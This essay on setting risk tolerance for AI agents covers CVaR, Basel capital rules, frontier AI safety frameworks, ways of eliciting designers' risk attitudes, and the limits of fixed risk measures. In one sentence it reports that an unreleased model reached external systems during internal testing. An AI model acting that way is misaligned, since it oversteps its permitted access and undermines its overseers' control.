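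Firms can also pass risk on to others without going bankrupt. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that investigators said would probably have prevented the crash. Its replacement delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms. Uber had in effect chosen the level of risk that pedestrians and the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, would bear.

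Uber's self-driving test car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators named the distraction of its safety driver, Vasquez, by her phone as the probable cause. Their chair also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this that a firm can't make its own choice someone else's by asking for approval at the last second.

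### How bank supervisors chose 97.5%

Banks can also pass their worst losses on to others, and supervisors have long set the risk level for them. The Basel Committee used to base capital for market risk on VaR at 99%, or α = 0.01 in the notation used here. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed a move to expected shortfall (CVaR), and the second consultation (2013) proposed a level of 97.5%, or α = 0.025.

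The Committee argued mainly that VaR doesn't capture how bad the losses in the tail are. It also found that the old VaR-based rules had encouraged banks to take on tail risk. It argued that a 97.5% confidence level would provide "a broadly similar level of risk capture" to the old 99%, with more stable results.

For normally distributed losses, the two requirements are almost identical. VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, which start 1.96 standard deviations above the average. Dividing the height of the standard bell curve at that point, 0.0584, by 0.025 gives an expected shortfall of 2.34 standard deviations above the average. A trading desk whose losses average zero with a standard deviation of $10 million would need about $23.3 million under the old rule and $23.4 million under the new one.

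The two rules differ more when large losses are more common than the normal distribution predicts. For a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, VaR at 99% is 2.62 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.91, about 11% higher. The difference is much larger for rare, all-or-nothing failures. A version of C that fails 0.9% of the time is worth 110 under the old rule, which does not count the failure at all, and about −110 under the new one.

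The Committee also said that expected shortfall was often less sensitive than VaR to extreme outliers. This is compatible with Cont and colleagues' finding that one extreme loss can move expected shortfall sharply and leave VaR unchanged. In a year of about 250 trading days, VaR at 99% depends on roughly the second- or third-worst day, while expected shortfall at 97.5% averages about the worst six. A change in the third-worst day alone can therefore move VaR a lot and expected shortfall only a little.

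So the Committee changed the risk measure but kept the level roughly the same. It justified 97.5% by its similarity to 99%, without arguing afresh that 99% had been the right amount of caution. Banks' capital had proved too small in the financial crisis, and the Committee responded partly by changing the data. Banks would have to calculate expected shortfall for the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005.

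Banks still built their own models after the level and the period were fixed. The Committee complained that its rules had become too reliant on internal models reflecting "a private view of risk", and it had found substantial differences between banks' calculations. It proposed to check each trading desk's forecasts against its actual losses and to make desks that failed use a standard formula. All banks would also have to publish how much capital the standard formula required.

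A regulator of AI agents would need similar checks. Suppose it requires α = 0.1 but accepts a firm's own estimate of how often C fails. If the firm puts the failure rate at 0.5% instead of 1%, C's CVaR rises from 49 to 79.5, and the agent picks C without breaking the rule.

Supervisors have weaknesses too. They know less than a bank about its positions, and they may be too cautious because they get blamed for failures but get no share of the profits. The Basel approach addresses part of this problem by having supervisors choose the risk measure and level while banks supply the probabilities, subject to tests. For AI agents, a regulator would also need to specify whose losses count. Users could then choose their own risk level within the regulator's limits, at least for losses that fall only on them.

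### Numbers in AI rules

AI regulators have not established a level like 99%. The closest thing to a Basel rule for advanced AI is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for providers to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns decisions about developing and releasing the most capable models, not the α in an agent's objective, but both depend on how much risk is acceptable.

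Under the Code, providers estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk, compare the risk with acceptance criteria that they write and justify themselves, and go ahead only if it is acceptable with a safety margin. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The provisions on estimating and accepting risk don't specify a tolerable probability of harm. Estimates can be as loose as "moderate", and the example of a numerical estimate uses placeholders, "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage".

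CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks, as long as they record how and why. Anthropic, for example, first released its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and brought three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions don't necessarily loosen the limits, but how firmly a limit set in advance binds a provider depends on the rules for changing it.

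Few companies make these decisions. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few firms could end up making choices about risk that millions of people used to make separately.

Company policies also tend to describe the standard in words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according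 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists nine developers whose policies use capability thresholds. Two, xAI and Magic, rely more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score measures what a model does in a test, so turning it into a probability of harm requires a further estimate.

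Some rules set numerical thresholds for the harm itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its definition of large-scale risk from Californian and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the definition covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has lobbied for a US bill with similar figures. The draft would let the government block a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage.

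These figures define how large a disaster has to be before a rule applies. A tolerance would also need a probability, such as one chance in a million per year, and none of them includes one. Even with a probability, a threshold of 50 deaths would work like VaR, because an incident that killed 51 people would count the same as one that killed 50,000.

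## Can a designer's tolerance for risk be measured?

Whoever has the authority to set an agent's risk level still has to work out which level they want, and few people could name an α. In preference elicitation, researchers find out a person's attitude to risk by asking them to describe it, offering them choices between gambles, or watching what they do.

The simplest method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that in a survey of 22,000 Germans by the economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, the answers predicted choices in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using the question to sort users into five classes, each with a ready-made agent. A user who answers 2 or 3 would get an agent that plans for them to reach the airport four hours before an international flight, while for a user who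 answers 7 or 8 it would be two hours. But an answer of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular α, so the designer has to decide how to convert answers into values of α.

Choices between gambles come closer to giving a number. In a list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, each line offers a safe gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the last. Someone who maximises the average payoff switches to the risky gamble on the fifth line. In their experiments, 56% to 81% of participants were more cautious than that, depending on the condition.

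An investment agent could instead learn from its user's trading record. The trades are real choices of the same kind the agent makes, but the record may not show which alternatives the user rejected.

### What one answer implies

Suppose a designer prefers policy A (60 for certain) to policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500). Under any distortion measure, C is worth 110 − 610 g(0.01), which is less than 60 only if g(0.01) is above 0.082. The designer therefore treats a 1% chance of disaster as if it were at least 8.2%. Anything else we infer from this preference depends on the family of measures we assume.

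| | If the designer uses CVaR | If the designer uses Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | α below 0.122 | λ above 0.93 |
| Value of policy B | At most 18 | At most 64 |
| Value of a normal return with average 100 and standard deviation 20 | At most 67 | At most 81 |

If the designer prefers A to C, CVaR implies that they also prefer A to B (100 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0), whereas Wang allows them to prefer B. A second question, about A and B, can therefore rule out CVaR. Under CVaR, preferring B to A requires an α above 0.25, but preferring A to C requires an α below 0.122. Wang fits both answers if λ is between 0.93 and 1.03.

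Standard lottery questions are of little use for measuring tolerance for rare disasters. Suppose someone switches to the risky gamble in Holt and Laury's list when the chance of the higher payoff reaches 70%. For any distortion measure, this implies that g(0.3) is below 0.552 and g(0.4) is above it. CVaR then gives a 1% event a weight of 1.4% to 1.8%, Wang gives it 2.6% to 4.7%, and proportional hazard gives it 5% to 10%. Only the last range includes the 8.2% needed to reject C. The rarest bad outcome in the list has a 10% chance, so the weight on a 1% disaster depends almost entirely on which formula is assumed.

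It is better to ask about the probability that matters and vary the size of the loss. If the designer is indifferent between A and a version of C that loses 200, then g(0.01) is 50/310, or about 0.16, whichever family g belongs to.

Even this assumes that the designer accepts the stated probabilities and values money in proportion to its amount. Someone who maximises the average but believes C fails more than 8.2% of the time will also choose A, and so will an entropic agent with β = −0.01. To detect the entropic agent, we can ask again with all the amounts divided by ten. The entropic agent then switches to C, but anyone using a distortion measure gives the same answer as before.

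### Learning from how people drive

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective that would explain observed behaviour. Most versions assume that people maximise average reward. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues instead assumed that people use a coherent risk measure, and tried to recover its risk envelope (the distributions it guards against).

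The method starts with an envelope containing every possible distribution, which gives the worst-case measure. It then removes distributions that would make the person's observed action too bad to be their best choice. In the running example, if someone chooses C over A, the method would remove every distribution in which C fails more than 8.2% of the time. If they choose A, it would remove nothing, because a worst-case agent would also choose A.

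The researchers tested the method on ten people in a driving game. Each participant used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as possible, with a large penalty for passing it. Every two seconds the leading car began one of five manoeuvres at random, with a 2.5% chance of slowing sharply. For a while after each manoeuvre began, participants faced no uncertainty, so their reactions showed how much they cared about distance and effort. Their position just before the next manoeuvre showed how they prepared for risk. Some participants dropped back each time in case the leading car slowed, while others stayed close throughout.

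After one minute of data per person, the model predicted the distance to the leading car better than a model that assumed average-maximising drivers for eight of the ten participants, though the improvement was small for three of those eight. For Participant 9, its error was about twice the other model's (11.6 compared with 5.6), because the method had removed almost nothing and so predicted nearly worst-case behaviour. The two models' average errors over all ten drivers were almost the same, at 5.85 and 5.96. The method clearly helps with cautious drivers, but with too little data it can greatly overestimate a person's caution.

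The method also can't separate drivers' attitudes to risk from their beliefs about probabilities. The participants knew the five manoeuvres but not how likely each was, and a minute of practice had a 47% chance of containing no sharp slowdown. A driver who dropped back may have been very cautious or may have overestimated how often the leader would slow. An agent that copies the recovered envelope copies any such mistake along with the driver's caution. The method also can't restore a distribution after removing it, so a driver who starts cautiously and later becomes bold will still look cautious.

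*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten participants. The risk-sensitive model again predicted behaviour better, especially when a collision was possible. The paper also proves that, for single decisions, the model's predictions eventually match the person's choices exactly.

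They avoided the entropic measure partly because of a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that slight caution about moderate losses can imply absurd caution about large ones. For example, if someone with an exponential utility function turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $770, however much they could win. A designer who fits the entropic measure to small bets could end up with an agent that refuses almost any serious risk.

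### Choosing the next question

In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) choose each question based on the previous answers. They start with 19 candidate measures. Twelve are versions of VaR, CVaR, blends of the two, and averages over a middle range of ranks. The other seven measure spread, such as the gap between a high and a low quantile. Their distortion functions fall as well as rise, so they aren't distortion measures in the usual sense. The list omits the plain average and the Wang and proportional hazard measures.

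Each candidate starts with the same probability. In each round, the person chooses between two gambles. In the tests, these came from the price histories of 100 large American companies. The method usually picks the question that best separates the two leading candidates. For each of the two, it calculates the loss from making the other's choice, then multiplies the two losses. Suppose the leaders are CVaR at 0.1 and CVaR at 0.2. If A is worth 11 more than C under the first, and C is worth 19.5 more than A under the second, offering A against C scores 11 × 19.5 = 214.5. Offering A against B scores zero because A is worth more under both measures. In 1% of rounds, the method instead picks two candidates at random and asks the question that best separates them.

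After each answer, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by 0.55 if the candidate agrees with the answer and by 0.45 if it disagrees, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Because the two factors are close together, one mistaken answer does little damage. The factors stay the same however strongly a candidate favours one gamble, so a near tie counts as much as an obvious choice.

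Liu, Liu and Wei prove that the method finds the right candidate if the person's true measure is on the list, no question is an exact tie for any candidate, and the person's chance of choosing consistently with that measure never falls below some level p above one half. With m questions and L candidates, and with confidence 1 − δ, the total probability left on the wrong candidates is at most

(L − 1) exp(−κ(2p − 1)πm + 2κ√(2ma))

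Here κ is the learning rate, 0.2 in the tests, and π is the chance that a question comes from randomly picking one particular pair of candidates. The term a grows only with the logarithm of m, so for large m the first term in the exponent dominates and the error shrinks almost exponentially.

This guarantee is too weak to help a designer decide how many questions to ask. With 19 candidates there are 171 pairs, and only 1% of questions come from a random pair, so π is 1 in 17,100. If the person is right 60% of the time and the designer wants 95% confidence, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until nearly 4 trillion questions have been asked.

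The simulations are much more encouraging. In some, the simulated person made more mistakes when two gambles were close in value. In others, the chance of a consistent choice was fixed at 90% or 60%. Even at 60%, the method had provisionally identified the true measure after about 100 rounds. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. After 100 questions that separate the true measure from one rival, about 60 answers favour the true measure and 40 favour the rival, which makes the odds about 55 to 1 for the true measure. Because of chance variation, though, the rival would still be ahead about 2% of the time.

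Liu, Liu and Wei also tested people whose true measure was missing from the list. When the true measure was CVaR at 0.05 (0.95 in their notation), the method settled on CVaR at 0.1 with a probability that converged to 1. They count this as a success because the two measures are close, but the difference in the tail is large. Someone who uses CVaR at 0.05 would prefer C to a guaranteed 60 only if its 1% loss were smaller than 140, while an agent that uses CVaR at 0.1 would accept a loss of up to 390. In the paper's trading experiment, an agent trained on CVaR at 0.05 bought in fewer situations than one trained on CVaR at 0.1.

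A probability of 1 therefore means only that the chosen measure fits the person's answers better than the other candidates do. A designer can check how well it fits by setting aside some of the answers and testing whether the measure predicts them.

The choosers in these tests were all simulated, each with a single fixed measure and independent random errors. The tests don't show that people have such a measure, or that they could read a hundred pairs of loss tables without tiring. People may also make systematic errors. Someone who consistently misreads small probabilities may get some questions wrong more than half the time, and further questions could then increase the method's confidence in the wrong measure.

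### Do people have a risk attitude to find?

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) measured the risk attitudes of 1,507 people with six behavioural methods. The results were inconsistent across methods, both in how much risk people took and in how they ranked against one another. Fitting the parameters of prospect theory didn't make the results consistent. Participants used different strategies in different tasks, and the researchers suggest that people may construct their preferences while answering.

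Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, using 39 measures that included questions about attitudes and everyday behaviour. Individual measures again agreed poorly. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives their average correlations as 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same type and 0.03 to 0.13 between types. But Frey and colleagues fitted a statistical model and found a general factor behind the measures. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, that factor accounts for 61% of the variance the model explains, and its retest reliability was 0.85 in 109 people who took the tests again after six months. A designer can use the factor to identify people who generally take more risks than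 others, but not to determine which α a person would want for a particular task.

The largest later analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding that methods disagree. It combined 358 measures and 579,114 respondents.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its type |
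|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in behavioural tasks, such as lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation between any two measures of risk tolerance was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. Noise could explain much of the disagreement among behavioural tasks, since two measures with a reliability of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.25. But noise can't explain the low correlations between types, since stated attitudes and behavioural tasks are reliable enough to correlate at up to about 0.39.

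The layout of a task can also affect the measurement. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Behavioural tasks showed no such link on average, but results varied widely with how the task presented the choices. A lottery question may therefore partly measure how well someone copes with its format.

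Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using choices between hypothetical lotteries to set an agent's risk tolerance. They prefer general self-reports and records of real behaviour, and would use population averages only as a starting point. One of their reasons is Holt and Laury's finding that people took fewer risks when the payoffs were real. People also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only with real payoffs. No distortion measure can reproduce that pattern, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive factor doesn't change how it ranks gambles.

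Attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life. In Dohmen and colleagues' survey, people's willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at about 0.5. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent start from the general 0–10 question and then learn from feedback in its own domain, without applying what it learns about someone's investments to their health. Bagaïni and colleagues' reliability figures support starting with a stated attitude instead of a lottery, but the designer must still choose α.

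A designer's answers can change without being inconsistent. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Shutian Liu, 2026) models a person whose attitude to risk changes with news, as it must to stay consistent with their original measure, much as a static CVaR agent's level shifts during an episode. Someone can steer that person's attitude by choosing what information to provide. An interviewer who tells a designer about recent accidents just before asking about C may get a different answer from one who describes a successful year.

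### Acting on partial answers

If a designer can answer only a few questions, one approach is to keep every spectrum consistent with the answers, value each policy using the spectrum that gives it the lowest value, and choose the policy with the highest such value. By Kusuoka's theorem, the resulting risk measure is still coherent and law-invariant.

Suppose the designer's true measure, which they can't state, puts 80% of its weight on the average and 20% on CVaR at 0.01. Under this measure, A is worth 60, B is worth 72 and C is worth −16.9. The designer answers three questions.

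| Answers so far | Worst value of B | Worst value of C | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −500 | A |
| Prefers A to C | 0 | −500 | A |
| Also prefers B to a certain 50 | 50 | −164.5 | A |
| Also prefers B to a certain 65 | 65 | −64 | B |

The first answer changes nothing because the worst-case measure also ranks A above C. The second shows that g(0.1) is at most 0.5, so B is worth at least 50. It also limits the weight on C's failure, g(0.01), to at most 0.45, because g is concave and any higher weight would push g(0.1) above 0.5.

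Until the third answer, the agent picks A although the designer would prefer B. A is worth 12 less than B by the designer's own valuation and returns 30 less on average. One well-chosen question removes this loss, but more questions like the first would not. When a designer can't answer further questions, the agent uses the most cautious risk tolerance consistent with their earlier answers, as it did with Participant 9.

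The approach also assumes that every answer is right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a mistake, the chance that ten answers contain no mistakes is only 35%, and a single mistake can exclude the true spectrum. Using the probabilities from a method like Liu, Liu and Wei's avoids this, but the designer must then decide how to combine the candidates. If CVaR at 0.1 and CVaR at 0.2 are equally likely, the agent picks C when it ranks options by their average value, which is 64.25 for C, but picks A when it ranks them by their worst value, which is 49 for C.

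### When designers disagree

If several designers share the decision, it is worth asking each of them again before trying to reconcile their answers. With a reliability of 0.25, one person's results on two occasions typically differ by about 87% as much as two different people's results, so much of the apparent disagreement may be noise.

Real disagreement can leave a group without a clear favourite. Suppose three designers use the following measures.

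| | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First designer: CVaR at 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 97.8 | C, B, A |
| Second designer: 0.8 × average + 0.2 × CVaR at 0.01 | 60 | 72 | −16.9 | B, A, C |
| Third designer: CVaR at 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 49 | A, C, B |
| Average of the three | 60 | 50.7 | 43.3 | A, B, C |
| Median of the three | 60 | 72 | 49 | B, A, C |
| Lowest of the three | 60 | 0 | −16.9 | A, B, C |

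Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. If they vote on two policies at a time, the order of the votes determines the winner.

Averaging the values is the same as averaging the spectra, so the result is still a spectral measure, but one extreme designer can change it greatly. If the third designer used the worst case, C's average value would fall from 43.3 to about −140. The median is less sensitive to one extreme designer, but it is usually not subadditive, as with the board that Castagnoli and colleagues describe. Taking the lowest value lets any one designer veto a policy they consider too dangerous, however highly the others value it.

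## Can one fixed risk measure express a designer's real tolerance for bad outcomes?

Elicitation methods assume that some risk measure matches the designer's attitude, but there may be none, even if the designer's answers are always consistent. The risk people tolerate can depend on the size of the stakes, how bad a disaster would be, whether a loss crosses some limit, and what the agent is doing. Each of these is hard to capture with a fixed measure, though some are harder than others.

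### Small stakes and large ones

Many designers would let an agent take an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $1.10, but not an even chance of losing $1 million or gaining $1.1 million. No distortion measure allows both choices. For an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110,

V = 110 − 210 g(0.5)

where g(0.5) is the weight on the worse half of outcomes. The agent refuses the bet if that weight is above 110/210, or about 0.524. Multiplying both amounts by any positive factor multiplies V by the same factor, so its sign stays the same. An agent that refuses the bet at one scale refuses it at every scale, and an agent that accepts it at one scale accepts it at every scale.

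An agent refuses the even bet for pennies even under very mild risk measures. It refuses under CVaR at any α below about 0.955, under Wang at any λ above 0.06, and under every spectral measure strict enough to reject policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500) in favour of policy A's certain 60. Rejecting C requires g(0.01) to be above 0.082. Because g is concave, it can't fall below the straight line from that point to g(1) = 1, so g(0.5) must be at least 0.536, which is enough to refuse the bet. A designer who wants an agent to avoid C's possible loss of 500 must therefore accept that it will also refuse the even bet for pennies, at least when it judges the bet alone.

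Positive homogeneity requires risk to grow in exact proportion to the size of a position, which leaves no room for extra caution about large stakes. As Castagnoli and colleagues recount, Artzner and colleagues argued directly for only half of this axiom. They said that risk should grow *at least* in proportion to size, because very large positions can be hard to sell. The other half follows from subadditivity, since two copies of a position can't have more than twice the risk of one.

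Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that expected utility has the opposite problem. Suppose someone with a concave utility function turns down the 100/110 bet at every level of wealth. The next $110 must be worth no more to them than the last $100, so the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of what it was with every $210 of added wealth. All the dollars they could ever gain are then worth at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 times what a dollar is worth to them now. They must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $2,310, however large the prize. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the figure to $1,000.

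Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, found that the refusals need to cover only a limited range of wealth. Someone who refuses the bet at every wealth level from $30,000 below their present wealth up to their present wealth must also refuse a nearly certain gain of $1 million that carries a 1-in-1,700 chance of losing $30,000.

Distortion measures avoid this problem. Safra and Segal point out that Yaari's theory, in which utility is linear, can combine strong caution about small bets with sensible caution about large ones. When g(0.5) is 0.6, for example, the agent accepts any 50-50 bet whose gain is more than 1.5 times its loss. That rule is reasonable for $10,000, but the agent also applies it to one cent, which was the original complaint.

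Rabin's argument does apply to many other theories. Safra and Segal extended it to several alternatives to expected utility, and the published version (2008) covers a more general class. Neilson (2001), in *Calibration results for rank-dependent expected utility*, extended it to theories that transform both outcomes and probabilities. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Resolving Rabin's paradox* that the method is to change the odds of the bet until the gain and the loss have equal weight after the probabilities are distorted. If the person still refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the refusal can only come from the utility function, and Rabin's arithmetic applies again.

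Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008), in *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, make a similar argument against probability weighting. They start with a gamble that pays 210 with probability i% and nothing otherwise, then move one percentage point of probability from each outcome to a middle payoff of 100. If someone prefers the changed gamble for every whole number i from 1 to 99, Yaari's theory implies that each percentile of outcomes has at least 1.1 times the weight of the next better one. The worse half then has at least 117 times the weight of the better half, and the person must prefer a certain 100 to an even chance of 11,830 or nothing. This is as absurd as Rabin's result, but it requires the same preference at all 99 probabilities, and a CVaR agent would lack that preference at some of them.

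The best reply to the stakes argument is that an agent's owner rarely faces one bet at a time. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers someone whose wealth is already uncertain for unrelated reasons. Suppose that background risk has a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, and a standard deviation of at least about $2,000. Accepting the 100/110 bet then never lowers the chance of ending above any given level of wealth, so no distortion measure ranks refusing the bet above accepting it. A bet ten times as large requires ten times as much background risk for the same result.

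Background risk lets a fixed measure treat small and large stakes differently. Suppose the agent uses CVaR at 0.1 and has a normally distributed background risk with a standard deviation of $3,000. Adding the 100/110 bet raises the CVaR of total wealth by about $1.80, while adding the tenfold bet lowers it by about $260, so the agent accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. However, the stake at which it switches depends on the background risk, which the designer may not have chosen or even know. The reply also fails for an agent that evaluates only the return of its own episode, as almost all the agents described so far do.

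### How bad is the disaster?

CVaR has a further problem with size, inside the tail. Suppose policy C's disaster costs D instead of 500 and has probability p, which is at most 0.1. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 110 − 10p(110 + D), so the agent prefers C to A whenever

p(110 + D) < 5

The agent will risk a disaster of any size if it is rare enough. The table shows the largest disaster the agent will risk to earn 110 instead of 60, with the Wang measure for comparison.

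| Probability of disaster | Largest D under CVaR at 0.1 | Largest D under Wang, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 390 | about 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,890 | about 2,620 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49,890 | about 15,200 |
| 1 in a million | 4,999,890 | about 573,000 |

If a loss of 50,000 would close the firm and a loss of 5,000 would only mean a bad year, few owners would accept a tenfold rise in the loss in exchange for a tenfold fall in its probability. *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) therefore concludes that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, is right only for a user who is risk-neutral between better and worse tail outcomes. A CVaR agent at 0.1 does give up C's higher average for A's certainty, so *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) goes too far when it states that CVaR makes no allowance for risk aversion at all. The agent is neutral only about how losses are spread within the worst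 tenth.

A designer can fix this and still use a fixed measure by choosing a spectrum that keeps falling inside the tail. *Spectral Risk Measures with an Application to Futures Clearinghouse Variation Margin Requirements* (2011) suggests an exponential spectrum, but its weights have a maximum, so the problem returns for rarer events. At r = 8.6, just strict enough to reject the original C, the agent accepts a very rare disaster whenever p(110 + D) is below about 5.8, which is almost the same rule as before. Wang's weights have no maximum, and the table shows the agent becoming relatively stricter as disasters get rarer and larger.

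So this argument counts against CVaR and other capped measures, but not against every fixed measure. It is also weaker for a large fleet of independent agents whose owner can absorb every loss.

### Limits on probability

Designers often state their tolerance as a limit, such as "at most a 1% chance of losing more than 400". This is a VaR limit. Föllmer and Weber define VaR by accepting a position if the probability of a shortfall is below a threshold. VaR isn't coherent, as the earlier example with two copies of C showed.

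A designer could replace the probability limit with a stricter one that requires the average of the worst 1% of episodes to be at least −400. Any policy that meets this CVaR limit also meets the probability limit. If more than 1% of episodes lost over 400, every episode in the worst 1% would lose over 400, and their average would be below −400. The reverse doesn't hold. Policy C loses 500 in exactly 1% of episodes, which the probability limit allows, but its CVaR at 0.01 is −500.

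The stricter rule can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose a regulator withdraws a firm's licence after any loss above 400, and consider two policies that otherwise return 110:

- The first loses 2,000 with probability 0.5%.
- The second loses 401 with probability 1.5%.

Only the first meets the probability limit. But its CVaR at 0.01 is −945, compared with −401 for the second, so an agent that maximises CVaR would choose the second and triple the chance of losing the licence.

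No other coherent measure can reproduce the limit either. Suppose two robots run C and never fail on the same day. Each has a 1% chance of losing more than 100, so each meets a limit of 1% on such losses. An owner with a half share in each robot loses 195 when either one fails, which happens 2% of the time, so the shared arrangement breaks the limit. But a coherent measure can't value the shared arrangement below the average of the two robots' values, so if it accepts both robots, it must accept the arrangement.

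How much this matters depends on what the designer meant by 400. If 400 is a round number that stands for "a lot", the designer probably does care whether the loss is 500 or 500,000, and CVaR is closer to their tolerance than the limit they stated. If something definite happens at 400, the limit is the real tolerance. The designer can then record each crossing as a separate cost of 1 and limit the average of that cost, which equals the probability of a crossing.

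### Different tasks and unknown odds

A designer may also treat the same probabilities differently depending on how well they know them. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish people who dislike bad outcomes from people who are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose years of records show that C fails 1% of the time. A new policy has the same payoffs, but its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 2%, and the designer's best estimate is 1%.

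At α = 0.2, an agent that uses the best estimate values both C and the new policy at 79.5 and would run either in place of A. The designer might well accept C but reject the new policy, and no law-invariant measure of the estimated returns can express that preference.

As in the earlier example with two models of C, the designer can instead have the agent take the worst value over the range of failure rates. At a 2% failure rate, the new policy's CVaR at 0.2 is 49, so the agent rejects it and still accepts C. Föllmer and Weber see the financial crisis as showing a need for measures that allow for several models. After the crisis, Britain's Turner Review criticised excessive reliance on a single model built from past data. The rule is still fixed, but someone has to decide how wide the range of failure rates should be.

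Tolerance also varies between tasks. A designer may let an agent run C with a firm's spare cash but not with someone's pension, even though the returns are the same in dollars. A defender of fixed measures can answer that if losing $500 from a pension does more harm, the reward should include that harm as well as the dollars. This works when the designer can identify and quantify the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues' retirement saver is a harder case because caution about each investment can conflict with caution about the final sum, so an adviser has to decide which attitude to follow.

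### Bending outcomes as well as probabilities

One obvious way to fix the stakes problem is to add a curved utility function to the distortion. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility does this with essentially the same formula as Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, but Buchak also defends it as rational. In a 2013 passage quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, she says that some people care more about the worst case "for purely instrumental reasons". They think that guaranteeing something moderately good serves their aims better than making something very good merely possible. On this view, the utility function describes how much someone wants an outcome, and the distortion function describes their strategy for getting what they want.

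Using both curves reduces the absurdities. With exponential utility alone, an agent needs β = −0.0059 to reject C, and it then refuses an even chance of losing $118, whatever the prize. If a mean-CVaR distortion with 4% of its weight on CVaR at 0.01 is applied first, β = −0.0017 is enough to reject C, and the agent doesn't refuse unlimited prizes until the possible loss reaches about $385. It also accepts the even chance of losing $1 or gaining $1.10, which an agent that rejects C using a spectral measure alone could not do. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue more generally that theories that transform both probabilities and outcomes are less prone to these problems than those that transform only one.

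Critics object that such an agent behaves badly when it makes choices in sequence. The mixture that puts 80% of its weight on the average and 20% on CVaR at 0.01 is a special case of Buchak's theory with linear utility. As shown earlier, an agent using this mixture prefers a guaranteed 75 to policy B, but reverses that preference when a coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or nothing.

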